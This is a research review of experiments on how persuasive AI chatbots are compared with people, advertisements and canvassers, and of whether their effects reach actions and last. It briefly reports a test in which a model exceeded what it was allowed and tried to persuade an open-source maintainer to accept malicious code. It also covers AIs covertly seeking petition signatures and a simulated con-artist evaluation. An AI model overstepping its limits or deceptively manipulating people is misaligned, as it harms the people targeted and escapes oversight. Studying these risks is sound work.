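Hackenburg and colleagues recruited UK adults for their 2025 study between December 2024 and May 2025. The three experiments had nearly 77,000 participants in total, but some people took part in more than one, so the number of individuals was 42,357. Participants answered three questions about a policy, chatted with one of 19 models for nine minutes on average and answered the same questions again. The control group had no persuasive conversation.

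Some participants instead read a 200-word message written by the same AI. GPT-4o's message moved people by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it added 2.9. GPT-4.5's message moved people by 6.9 points, and a conversation added 3.6. The reported advantages of conversation are 41 and 52 per cent, although 2.9 is about 48 per cent of 6.1.

Conversation was clearly more persuasive than a short message, but a nine-minute chat also contains much more text. Asking another group to read a full transcript of someone else's conversation would show how much of the advantage came from the dialogue itself. Walter's smaller experiment found no significant difference between a chat and a written list of arguments.

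The researchers also randomly assigned each AI one of eight persuasion strategies. AIs instructed to supply facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for those given a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to participants' moral values and drawing out their views before arguing, both well-known psychological strategies, did worse than the basic instruction. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

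Random assignment shows that the instruction to use facts made these models more persuasive. It doesn't prove that the number of claims was the reason, because a message full of facts may also be longer or sound more expert. The claims also didn't have to be true to persuade. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. But telling another model to make up information didn't significantly increase persuasion, so the false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims.

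Post-training, the further training developers give a model after it has learned from a large body of text, also made models more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a separate model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, and the chatbot then sent that reply. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3-point effect of two open-source models, but only about 0.6 points to the effect of commercial models, perhaps because their possible replies were more alike.

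Personalisation mattered less. Giving the AI information such as a participant's age, politics and initial opinion added 0.4 points on average, and no personalisation method added more than 1 point. These figures compare an AI that had a profile of the participant with one that didn't. Both could respond to what the participant wrote, so the result doesn't show that tailoring an argument to someone's objections is useless.

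### Ordinary people as opponents

Many studies compare AI with another participant, who is easy to recruit but may not be very persuasive. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people took part in short debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant defended a randomly assigned side against GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

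GPT-4 with personal information raised the odds of greater agreement by 81 per cent compared with a human opponent who had no such information. Without it, GPT-4 raised the odds by 22 per cent, with an interval from −16 to 77 per cent, so it had no clear advantage. The second result fits the rough parity that Hölbling and colleagues found when they pooled earlier experiments.

Salvi and colleagues also express the 81 per cent result by saying that GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4 per cent of the time (1.812 / (1 + 1.812) = 0.644). This figure leaves out cases in which the AI and the human were equally persuasive, so it doesn't mean that GPT-4 changed 64 per cent of people's minds.

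Most of the debates moved participants further towards the side they had been told to defend, perhaps because people tend to convince themselves when they argue for something. GPT-4 with personal information was the only type of opponent that avoided this, which explains part of its advantage over human opponents. However, its instructions put it at a disadvantage by limiting it to one or two sentences at each stage, while people usually wrote more.

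The original paper reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with personal information than without it (p = 0.04). *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) fixes a miscalculation in this comparison and gives the correct p-value as 0.07. GPT-4 with personal information still beat the human opponents, but the experiment no longer shows that the information was the reason. The gain of 0.4 points in the much larger UK study suggests that the information may have helped only a little.

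### Paying people to persuade

People may argue better if they have something to gain. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid human persuaders a bonus when a quiz taker chose the answer they were promoting, which was right for some questions and wrong for others. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, so they had a reason to resist bad advice.

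Quiz takers chose the promoted answer 67.5 per cent of the time when the persuader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 59.9 per cent when it was a human, a lead of 7.6 percentage points for the AI. Many would have chosen that answer without any help, so measuring how much difference the persuaders made requires a comparison with a third group, which took the quiz alone.

| Persuader | Correct answers when promoting the right one | Correct answers when promoting the wrong one |
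|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Claude's lead also shrank by about a point per question, from about 13 points on the first question to roughly 4 on the tenth. Quiz takers became less willing to follow Claude's wrong answers, while their response to human persuaders stayed about the same. A one-question quiz would have made Claude look much more persuasive than a longer one.

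In a follow-up, another model, DeepSeek V3, had no significant overall advantage over humans. The researchers recruited no new human persuaders and instead reused the human results from the first experiment, limited to the question types in both experiments. Because they did not randomly assign people between the two experiments, this comparison is weaker than the one with Claude.

Claude had a clear lead over persuaders who were paid to win, while GPT-4 without personal information had no clear lead over unpaid ones, although we might expect paid opponents to be harder to beat. The two studies also used different AI models and tasks, so comparing them can't show the effect of pay. Liu and colleagues had no unpaid persuaders for comparison. Even with a bonus on offer, people wrote an average of 14 words per question, compared with Claude's 70.

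### Debaters and canvassers

The 2026 contest is a better test of how the choice of human affects the result, because Hackenburg and colleagues used the same kind of task throughout. In its first three studies, which all measured opinions, participants discussed one of ten UK policies with a person or an AI for a median of 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell participants which one they were talking to.

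| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 87 | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Received the issues 7 days ahead | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research and 5 practice conversations | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
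| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 more hours, using a coaching tool | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The tournament winners were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 online workers who competed over four rounds. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They also voted on which policies to use, so everyone argued for positions the debaters thought they could defend well.

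The pay gave the human persuaders good reason to try. Debaters earned £30 an hour and canvassers £140, and the best persuader in each of these groups won £1,000. Debaters and tournament winners also received a bonus for each conversation, based on how persuasive they were relative to the AI.

For the coaching, 43 debaters returned to practise against the AI that had beaten them. They could read its instructions, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and check what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54 per cent more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1 point, which could easily have been chance. The AI's lead of 4.1 points over them comes from that study alone. Measured the same way, its lead over the debaters before coaching was 6.0 points, not the 4.6 in the table.

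No individual matched the AI either. The highest estimate for any person was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI in the first two studies. However, each person had only about 8 to 25 conversations, so the estimates of individual ability relied heavily on group averages, and an exceptional persuader would be hard to spot.

The canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers, yet they did no better than the tournament winners. Their experience may not transfer well to typing, where they can't use tone of voice, facial expressions or physical presence as they would on a doorstep. The result is good evidence about written conversation with strangers but much weaker evidence about canvassing in person. In a fourth study, the AI also raised more money for charity than canvassers did.

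The relevant figure depends on what the AI would replace. The 5.9-point lead matters to a campaign that is considering replacing canvassers with chatbots in its written conversations. If people would otherwise have had no political conversation, the AI's full effect of about 13 points is more relevant.

### Is it fair to slow the AI down?

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. The elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore tested a version of the AI that wrote about 55 words per message and waited about 92 seconds before each reply.

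The slower AI tied with the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6). The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Participants also rated the slower AI's arguments as weaker and said they learned less from it, though it seemed more human.

This is a fairer test of whether AI chooses better arguments than an expert does. Without the limit, the AI can make many more points, some of which are likely to work. The tie suggests that the AI's advantage comes mainly from quantity and speed, not from special insight into the other person.

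The limit removes an ability AI would have in a real messaging campaign, where nobody would make a chatbot wait 92 seconds before replying. The unrestricted result is the better guide to such a campaign if people will read messages of nearly 300 words, as these paid participants seem to have done. The AI's lead might shrink in a spoken conversation, because nobody can take in 300 words in a second, but these studies didn't test speech.

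Even with the limit, the slower AI wrote roughly a quarter more words in total than the coached debaters, because its conversations averaged 6.4 turns and theirs averaged 4.7. It also kept its instruction to persuade through information, which may not be the best strategy for short messages. Because the researchers changed length and speed together, we can't tell which mattered more.

Speeding up the humans could also have made the contest more equal. Participants couldn't paste text, and persuaders couldn't start typing until the other person had replied. The paste ban kept AI-written text out of the human conversations, but a real campaign worker could use prepared paragraphs. Letting human persuaders do the same might have closed some of the gap without limiting the AI.

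### Campaign advertisements

Political campaigns already pay for advertisements, so they need to know whether a chatbot would work better. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) made this comparison in August 2025. Participants watched an unrelated video, watched a 30–60 second video of someone arguing for cheaper college tuition for undocumented immigrants, or chatted with one of four AI models that argued for the same policy. The human video raised support by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3 on average.

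The AI's lead over this video is credible because the researchers randomly assigned people within one survey and asked them all the same question. But the chatbot typically wrote more than 600 words, far more than anyone can say in a minute, so part of its lead comes from holding people's attention for longer.

In their earlier study, Chen and colleagues found that AI was only about as persuasive as campaign advertisements. The 2026 paper attributes the change to better models. This is plausible, but the team didn't retest Claude 3.5, which it had used in the earlier study, alongside the newer models.

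Other researchers have no advertisement group and borrow a figure from another study. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* compares its results with a finding that campaign advertisements move vote choice by 0.7 percentage points. If Chen and colleagues had divided their 20.3 points by that figure, they could have reported that AI was 29 times as persuasive as an advertisement, whereas dividing by the result for their own video gives 1.5 times.

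The first ratio is misleading for several reasons:

- **Outcome:** The 0.7 points concern votes for a candidate, which people rarely change. The 20.3 points concern support for a policy that many people may never have thought about.
- **Timing:** Chen and colleagues asked their question immediately after the conversation. An advertising study that waits even a few days will usually find a smaller effect, because some of it will have faded.
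- **Audience:** Paid survey participants may respond differently from voters who have already seen dozens of advertisements.

The ratio also has no upper limit, because the 0.7 points it divides by were not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Chen and colleagues had to borrow a figure themselves after a technical fault replaced their video against a higher minimum wage with a blank page. A similar video in their earlier study had moved people by 9.7 points, or 5.9 after they adjusted the result to match the new participants. The chatbots moved people by 13.6 points, which is 1.4 times the unadjusted figure and 2.3 times the adjusted one. The adjustment made this much difference even though the two groups of participants differed only slightly on average and the same team had run both surveys in nearly the same way. A figure borrowed from an unrelated study is likely to be much less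 reliable.

### Comparing one AI with another

In November 2025, Chen and colleagues ran a second experiment with 6,157 people and four models, each of which argued against the participant's existing view on immigration or the minimum wage. On average, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most persuasive at 18.7 percentage points and Grok 4 the least at 11.8. But the ranking changed depending on whether the model was simply told to persuade or was given the fact-based instruction that had worked best in the 77,000-person study.

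| Model | Simple instruction | Fact-based instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

GPT-5 came first with the simple instruction and last with the fact-based one. These estimates are fairly uncertain, with standard errors of 2 to 5 points, but an older OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, also did worse with the fact-based instruction in the August experiment. A comparison may therefore favour some models even when they all get the same instruction. In the contest with human experts, every AI got the fact-based instruction, so the results may understate what the OpenAI models could do.

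Chen and colleagues then had an AI rate the strategies used in 4,790 conversations. Participants' opinions changed more in conversations where the chatbot urged them to do something, such as sign a petition, while citing sources and numbers made no clear difference. The first finding doesn't show that calls to action work, because the chatbot may mostly urge action when people already seem convinced. The second suggests that facts may matter less for some newer models than the 2025 study found for older ones.

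Results for any one model go out of date quickly. By the time Chen and colleagues ran their second experiment, three of the four models from August had newer versions. A model can also change while keeping its name. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points, more than the researchers would expect from training a model with 100 times as much computing power.

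It is also hard to measure progress by comparing new results with old ones. Chen and colleagues tested Grok 4 in both of their experiments, and its average effect fell from about 15 points to 12. The most likely reason is that the participants and the positions it argued for had changed. Including an older model in each new experiment helps researchers separate such changes from real differences between models.

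Negative results become outdated faster than positive ones. The finding that AI was no more persuasive than a campaign advertisement applied to the models of its time and may not hold for later ones. A finding that AI can out-argue elite debaters in writing will remain true of AI in general, even if a later model is less persuasive or refuses to try.

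## Do changed answers lead to changed actions?

Most experiments on AI persuasion record answers to questions, but people who use AI to persuade usually want someone to do something. A campaign needs votes, and a fraudster needs the victim to pay, whatever the victim believes. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute's summary of its research, describes a cybersecurity test in which a model went beyond what the test allowed and tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The maintainer's opinion of the code mattered only if it led them to accept it.

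### From judging a text to casting a vote

The table orders possible outcomes by how close they are to political action, using the tram line as an example.

| Outcome | Example | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of a text | Grading an argument for the tram line from 1 to 5 | Whether the reader's own opinion moved |
| Agreement | Rating support for the tram line at 60 out of 100 | Whether the person cares enough to do anything |
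| Intention | Saying "I would sign a petition for it" | Whether the person follows through |
| Mock act | Writing a post that nobody else will see | Whether the person would do it for real |
| Small real act | Signing a petition or giving 20p | Whether the person would accept a larger cost |
| Costly real act | Giving £20 a month or canvassing for a weekend | How the person would vote |
| Recorded vote | Appearing in official records as having voted | Which side the person voted for |

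Researchers who want to know whether AI spreads false beliefs should measure beliefs, and their study isn't necessarily worse than one that measures actions. The mistake is to measure one outcome, such as belief, and draw a conclusion about a later one, such as action.

Demanding actions are hard to study because few people take them. Suppose 1 person in 100 would start a monthly donation without persuasion, and an AI raises that to 2 in 100. A study would need about 2,300 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

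Intentions are much easier to measure than behaviour, but people don't always act on them. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?*, pooled 47 experiments that changed people's intentions and then measured their behaviour. The experiments changed intentions by 0.66 SD on average and behaviour by 0.36 SD, a little over half as much. People forget or run out of time, and some never meant what they said.

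The average from those experiments is a good reason to suspect that the shifts in voting intention Lin and colleagues found before three elections would have produced smaller shifts in actual votes. But the experiments predate today's chatbots, and their average can't be used to calculate how much smaller the shifts in votes would have been.

### Rating arguments from a forum

Despite its name, OpenAI's ChangeMyView evaluation belongs in the first row of the table. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), the safety report for one of the company's models, describes the method. OpenAI collected posts from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, along with persuasive replies written by humans, and had its models write their own replies. Human evaluators read a post with either a human or an AI reply and graded how persuasive the reply was from 1 to 5, producing 3,000 grades in total.

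OpenAI then calculated the probability that a randomly chosen AI reply was graded higher than a randomly chosen human one, and treated this as the AI's percentile among humans. GPT-4o, o1 and two related models all scored roughly 80 to 90. The company concluded that they were persuasive but not clearly superhuman, which would have required a score above 95.

The evaluators hadn't written the posts and may never have held the opinions in them. Nobody measured their views before and after they read a reply, so the evaluation couldn't detect whether the reply changed their minds. A high percentile shows only that the evaluators usually judged the AI's arguments to be more persuasive, and Chen and colleagues pointed out that such judgements are a poor guide to actual persuasion.

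The percentile also doesn't show how large the difference was. If every human reply received a 3 and every AI reply a 4, the AI would score 100 with a lead of a single point. OpenAI doesn't explain how it counted ties, which affect the score. If human and AI replies were equally good and their grades were spread evenly from 1 to 5, a fifth of all pairs would tie, and the AI would have the higher grade only 40 per cent of the time.

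*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an article for the research organisation Forethought, compares GPT-4o's score in OpenAI's evaluation with its 98th-percentile result in the University of Zurich's Reddit test. Linch takes the gap as a sign that ordinary experiments underestimate AI's persuasive power. That may be true, but the comparison is weak evidence for it, because outside readers graded the replies in OpenAI's evaluation, while the Reddit result counted awards from the people who had written the posts. The human replies also differed between the two tests.

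The evaluation no longer has a formal role in OpenAI's decisions about releasing models. The company used it under its Preparedness Framework, a policy for assessing severe risks before release. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card*, from early 2025, still refers to two persuasion evaluations with human participants, presumably including this one. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* announced that the company would handle persuasion risks outside the framework, such as by restricting political campaigning and investigating misuse. OpenAI first applied the new version to o3 and o4-mini, and persuasion wasn't one of the three risk categories it tracked for their release. The company may still run the ChangeMyView evaluation internally.

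In OpenAI's MakeMePay evaluation, one model played a con artist and GPT-4o played someone who had just received $100, so neither the victim nor the money was real. With its safety measures in place, o1 obtained a payment in 27 per cent of 1,000 conversations, 3 percentage points more than without them, but it obtained only 4 per cent of the available money, 1 percentage point less than without them. The ranking of the two versions therefore depended on whether payments or dollars were counted.

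### Real petitions

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether AI could persuade people to sign real petitions. They ran two preregistered experiments with 14,779 UK adults, some of whom took part in both. They randomly assigned each participant one of eight petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, voting reform and the treatment of mother pigs.

About four in five participants talked to an AI instructed to get them to sign and not to reveal that aim. The others talked to an AI about a neutral topic, such as fluoride or recycling. Conversations lasted seven minutes on average.

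Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they wanted to sign. Anyone who did could go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition, and click to sign. The researchers counted only people who completed every step as having signed, so they measured action and not just intention.

In the first experiment, participants could also give the organisation part of a bonus worth between 50p and £4, or click a screen up to 100 times to raise 3p per click for it. In both experiments, participants could send money to another charity instead.

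| Effect compared with a neutral chat | September 2025 (8,000 people) | March 2026 (9,950 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 points | +19.7 points |
| Chose the petition's organisation over another charity | +11.3 points | +6.1 points |
| Gave from the bonus | +8p | Not measured |
| Clicked to raise money | +2.3 clicks | Not measured |

The clicking result is the weakest because it loses statistical significance when the petition on child poverty is excluded. The effect on signing is much harder to attribute to chance or to a single topic.

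The effect on petition signing was larger in the second experiment, only partly because that experiment tested new persuasion strategies. Both experiments included an instruction to supply facts about the issue, and the effect of that instruction on signing rose from about 12 points to 16. Newer models, different petitions or different participants may account for that rise.

These results are strong evidence that a short conversation with an AI can lead people to take a small political action. Some participants may have signed to please the researchers or the chatbot, but agreeing to receive an organisation's emails is a bigger commitment to make out of politeness than moving a slider. The researchers didn't store the names and addresses, which protected participants' privacy but made it harder to know how many signatures were genuine.

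It is less clear how much of the effect came from skilful persuasion. The control group talked about an unrelated topic, and a plain description of the campaign might have produced many of the same signatures. All eight strategies in the second experiment raised signing by 16.2 to 23.7 points, so the choice of strategy mattered less than having the conversation.

### Did attitude change predict action?

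In the second experiment, the AI raised support for the petitions by only 0.15 SD. The effect on signing was at least 0.39 SD, since a yes-or-no outcome can't have a standard deviation of more than 50 percentage points. Researchers who measured only support would have thought the AI much less effective.

Hackenburg and colleagues also checked whether the versions of the AI that raised support most gained the most signatures. The first experiment compared 15 versions (five models, each with three types of instruction), and the correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signatures was 0.05. Across the eight strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18. Neither correlation was statistically significant.

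These correlations are very uncertain because they rest on so few versions. A standard approximation gives 95 per cent intervals of about −0.47 to 0.55 for the first and −0.60 to 0.79 for the second. Sampling error in each version's estimated effect also tends to pull the correlations towards zero. So the correlations alone can't rule out a fairly strong relationship.

The results for the fact-based instruction are more convincing. In the first experiment, that instruction raised support by 0.20 SD, compared with 0.07 SD for instructions drawn at random from a pool of 200, but the two had almost the same effect on signing, about 12 and 13 points respectively. In the second experiment, it was the most effective strategy for changing attitudes and the least effective for gaining signatures.

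The best strategy for gaining signatures let the AI choose from all the others. Helping people plan when, where and how they would act was second, raising signing by 21.2 points. Leading them through increasingly specific commitments raised it by 20.6 points.

Versions of the AI that left participants feeling they had learned more also changed their attitudes more, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments. But the correlations between perceived learning and signing were slightly negative and not significant.

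People who change their minds may still be more likely to act. The researchers compared versions of the AI, and a version can gain signatures without changing many minds if it persuades existing supporters to sign. That seems to have happened here. In exploratory analyses, the AI mainly changed the attitudes of people who didn't already support the petition and the behaviour of those who did.

The finding is a problem for studies that rank persuaders by how far they move opinions. In the contest with debaters and canvassers, the AI's lead seemed to come mainly from supplying more facts, the approach that did worst at gaining signatures. An AI that beats canvassers at changing opinions might therefore lose to them at raising money.

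### AI against professional fundraisers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in the fourth study of *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, the first version of their paper on that contest. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for Save the Children from 2016 to 2023. Participants chatted in writing with either a canvasser or Claude Opus 4.6 for a median of 10 minutes, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity.

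The AI had instructions to use concrete facts about what individual donations achieve. Unlike facts about an issue, these show people what their own donation would accomplish.

| | Extra donation per person, compared with a neutral chat | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Canvassers | 6.4p | 0.0p to 12.8p |
| AI | 17.2p | 11.3p to 23.1p |
| AI's lead | 10.8p | 6.4p to 15.1p |

The paper describes the AI as "nearly 3x more effective", a ratio of about 2.7 (17.2 divided by 6.4). A revised version gives effects of 21.3p and 6.6p, a ratio of more than three.

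The lead in pence is more reliable than the ratio because the canvassers' own effect is very uncertain. The same 10.8p lead would make the AI 1.8 times as effective as the canvassers if they raised an extra 12.8p, but almost 12 times as effective if they raised an extra 1p.

Talking to the AI rather than a canvasser raised the share of people who donated by 6 percentage points, and donors in the AI group gave 12.9p more on average. The comparison of donation sizes is less reliable because random assignment doesn't guarantee that the people who chose to donate were similar in both groups.

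Participants also rated the AI higher on all seven persuasive techniques the researchers asked about, including six that weren't in its instructions. The AI may have used those six anyway, or people who enjoyed the conversation may have rated everything about it more highly.

Linch argues that the study substantially overstates its result because the donations were "fractions of a pound" and may be weak evidence of real giving. This is a serious objection. According to the paper, AppcoUK's earlier campaigns raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36.50 each. Someone who gives away 17p more of a bonus may not give £36.50 of their own money.

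The canvassers' pay also made the study very different from ordinary fundraising. At £140 an hour, a 10-minute conversation cost about £23 and raised an extra 6.4p. No charity could operate like this, though the pay doesn't make the comparison with AI unfair, since both sides were asking for the same money.

The best reply to Linch is that participants gave up real money. Each extra penny for the charity was a penny less for them, while moving a slider from 50 to 60 costs nothing. They were also taking a paid survey, so even small sums probably mattered to some of them.

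That reply shows that the AI influenced actions as well as words, but it doesn't justify applying the ratio to larger gifts. Giving a few pence is a cheap way to be polite to a pleasant conversation partner. With £50 at stake, people might ask harder questions or care more about whether they were talking to a real representative of the charity. Hackenburg and colleagues call the behaviour "consequential but low-stakes" and say that results may differ for voting or for large or regular donations.

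In the petition experiments, the AI raised donations by 8p across all bonuses and by 12p among people whose bonus was £2 or £4. The effect persisted with larger bonuses, but £4 is still a small sum, so this is a limited test of larger amounts.

### Errors in both directions

It is tempting to treat attitude change as an upper limit on behaviour change, as if some people who change their minds will act and nobody else will. In a hypothetical experiment with two AIs, each talks to 1,000 people, of whom 500 already support a petition:

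- **The first AI** wins over 100 opponents, and 15 of them sign. Support rises by 10 percentage points and signing by 1.5.
- **The second AI** changes nobody's opinion but persuades 75 existing supporters to sign. Support doesn't rise at all, while signing rises by 7.5 points.

In a survey of attitudes, the first AI would look more persuasive and the second would look harmless. But the second could matter more in an election, because getting supporters to turn out can win votes without changing anyone's preference.

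Attitudes can also change when behaviour doesn't. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, GPT-4o was about as good at raising belief as at lowering it. But when participants wrote mock social media posts, GPT-4o's arguments against a conspiracy theory had a large beneficial effect on the posts, while its arguments for one had little effect. People may hesitate to promote a theory in public when they have become only somewhat more inclined to believe it. Predictions of a theory's spread based on the belief ratings could therefore have overestimated the danger. However, the posts were not real, so they don't establish what participants would have shared with friends.

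Walter's experiment on Ukraine also changed opinions without significantly changing what people clicked on afterwards. However, clicking depends on many things besides one opinion, so an experiment can be large enough to detect a change in attitude and still miss a real change in behaviour.

No general rule converts an effect on attitudes into an effect on actions. If a study measures only attitudes, the effect on actions could be smaller or larger than the results suggest, and the error probably depends on how many participants already agreed with the message.

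### What the secret ballot hides

Voting is the action that matters most in many arguments about AI persuasion, and researchers can observe only part of it. In the UK and the US, official records show who voted, but the secret ballot hides which candidate each person chose. Researchers can ask people after the election how they voted, but the answers are again self-reports. People may misremember, hide an unpopular choice or try to stay consistent with what they said earlier.

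Suppose participants name their preferred candidate and then talk to an AI that either encourages them to vote or discourages them from voting. Comparing the groups' turnout records would show whether the AI had affected how many of a candidate's supporters voted, but not whether anyone had switched candidates.

To detect switching, researchers would have to compare published results from whole areas. For example, an AI might raise a candidate's support by 5 percentage points among the people it talks to. If it talks to 20 voters in a polling district of 1,000, the candidate gains one vote on average, or 0.1 points. If results in similar districts have a standard deviation of 3 points, then by the sample-size formula, researchers would need about 14,000 districts per group to detect that gain.

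If half the voters in each treated district talked to the AI, the gain would be 2.5 points, and about 23 districts per group would be enough. But an experiment that reached half the voters could change who won. Researchers could reduce that risk by having the AI support one candidate in some districts and the opponent in others, though they would still change real votes.

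## How long do the effects last?

Unlike a signature on a petition, a change of opinion can fade. Most of the effects described so far come from questions that participants answered within minutes of a conversation, but a campaign that talks to voters in September needs to know how much of the effect will remain in November.

Persistence is a simple ratio:

persistence = later effect / immediate effect

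Both effects compare the treatment group with the control group, so a fall in support that the two groups share doesn't count as fading.

### Why an early answer can mislead

Zaller, whose two-step account of persuasion Chen and colleagues borrowed, also argued that people often have no fixed opinion on a policy and answer from whatever considerations come to mind. Suppose a voter can think of two considerations for the tram line and two against, and rates it at 50 out of 100. An AI then supplies four more in its favour. Minutes later, six of the eight considerations favour the line, and the voter answers 75. After a month the voter remembers only one of the AI's four, so three out of five favour the line and the voter answers 60. The voter was sincere each time, but only 10 points of the 25-point increase remain, a persistence of 40 per cent.

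The eight-week field experiment by Velez and colleagues gives some support to this account. Covert persuasion moved participants by 0.034 SD overall. The effect was 0.059 SD among those who had a conversation suited to the topic within a week of the final survey, and 0.099 SD among those who had one within 24 hours. Participants weren't randomly assigned to these groups, though, and people who ask a chatbot about money the day before a survey may differ from everyone else.

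The speed of decay matters for elections. If a conversation raises support by 5 points and half of the remaining effect disappears every week, only about 0.3 points are left after four weeks. If half disappears every four weeks, 2.5 points are left. Persuasion could still do harm even if it decayed very fast, because a campaign could save its conversations for the last weekend before the vote or urge people to fill in a postal vote straight away.

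### Television advertising in Texas

The best-known case of fast decay comes from the opening months of the 2006 campaign for governor of Texas. Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011), in *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, studied about $2 million of television and radio advertising for the incumbent. They randomized when the television advertisements started in each media market and how often they ran, and tracked opinion with a telephone poll.

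According to J-PAL, the effect lasted no more than a week after the advertising stopped and was gone before the March primary. J-PAL calculates that a shift of 5 percentage points among 14 million voters means persuading 700,000 people. At about $3 million for a week of the heaviest advertising, that is less than $5 per vote, but little of the effect might remain a week or two later.

### What happened after conversations with AI

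*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) makes the best-known claim of lasting AI persuasion. Believers in conspiracy theories talked to GPT-4 Turbo about a theory they had chosen, while a control group had an unrelated conversation. The AI reduced belief by about 20 per cent on average, for example from 80 to 64 on a 0–100 scale. In the first of two studies, the researchers asked participants again after 10 days and after two months. Nieman Lab quotes their conclusion that the effect "persisted undiminished for at least 2 months".

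*Science* later issued an expression of concern about this article. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues published corrected data, with 2,044 people in the main analysis and 748 in the study with follow-ups. The reduction is still about 20 per cent and still present at two months, so the errors don't seem to have produced the result.

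Persuasion on political issues faded more. Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again one month after the first experiment in their 77,000-person study. In one set of conversations with GPT-4o, 36 per cent of the immediate effect remained, and in another, 42 per cent. These conversations had first moved people by about 9 points, so between 3 and 4 points were left.

Sheen (2025) followed people for longer in *Durable attitude change using active processing*, a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo. GPT-3.5 generated arguments for allowing people to buy and sell kidneys, while a control group wrote a paragraph about their own views.

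| Time of measurement | Participants | Effect compared with the control group | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 632 | 0.42 SD | |
| 1 week | 499 (79%) | 0.26 SD | 62% |
| 7 weeks | 449 (71%) | 0.14 SD, not significant | 33% |
| 18 weeks | 350 (55%) | 0.13 SD, not significant | 31% |

Sheen concludes that the change lasted 18 weeks. People who had talked to the AI were still 0.32 points more favourable than at the start, on a nine-point scale, a statistically significant rise (p = 0.012). The control group had hardly changed. But only 85 people remained in the control group, and the difference between the two groups' changes could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.15). The data are compatible both with an effect that lasted and with one that disappeared.

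The thesis also reports that only arguments told as stories still had an effect after seven weeks. Compared with participants' starting views, the change was 0.22 SD for stories, which was just statistically significant, and 0.19 SD for arguments about the good of society, which just missed significance. This small difference gives little reason to think that the effects of stories last longer.

Sheen attributes lasting change to conversation making people think harder than reading does. This is plausible, but the experiments had no comparison group that only read the arguments. In a second experiment, participants who said they vividly remembered the conversation had changed their views more, while accurate memory of the argument made no difference. Being persuaded may make a conversation memorable, rather than the other way round.

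### Was it really a third?

Accounts of the US election experiment by Lin and colleagues usually say that a third of the effect remained a month later. That figure comes from relating each participant's change at the follow-up to the same participant's immediate change, not from comparing the group that talked to a pro-Harris AI with the group that talked to a pro-Trump one. The slope was 0.34, so someone who had moved 10 points further than another participant straight after the conversation had moved, on average, 3.4 points further by the follow-up.

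Lin and colleagues preregistered this method because it has more statistical power. In their simulations, it detected persistence 85 per cent of the time, versus 41 per cent for a direct comparison of the groups.

The trouble is that a slope of this size can appear without any persuasion. Suppose people answer the same question three times, nobody tries to influence them, and every pair of answers has a correlation of r. If someone's first answer was careless, the second and third will tend to differ from it in the same direction. The method would then give a slope of

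r / (1 + r)

which is 0.44 if r is 0.8. The simulations couldn't reveal this problem, because they assumed that only the AI changed people's answers between the first two measurements.

Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids the problem. In that comparison, 26 per cent of the effect remained, about 0.8 points on the 100-point scale, which wasn't significantly different from zero.

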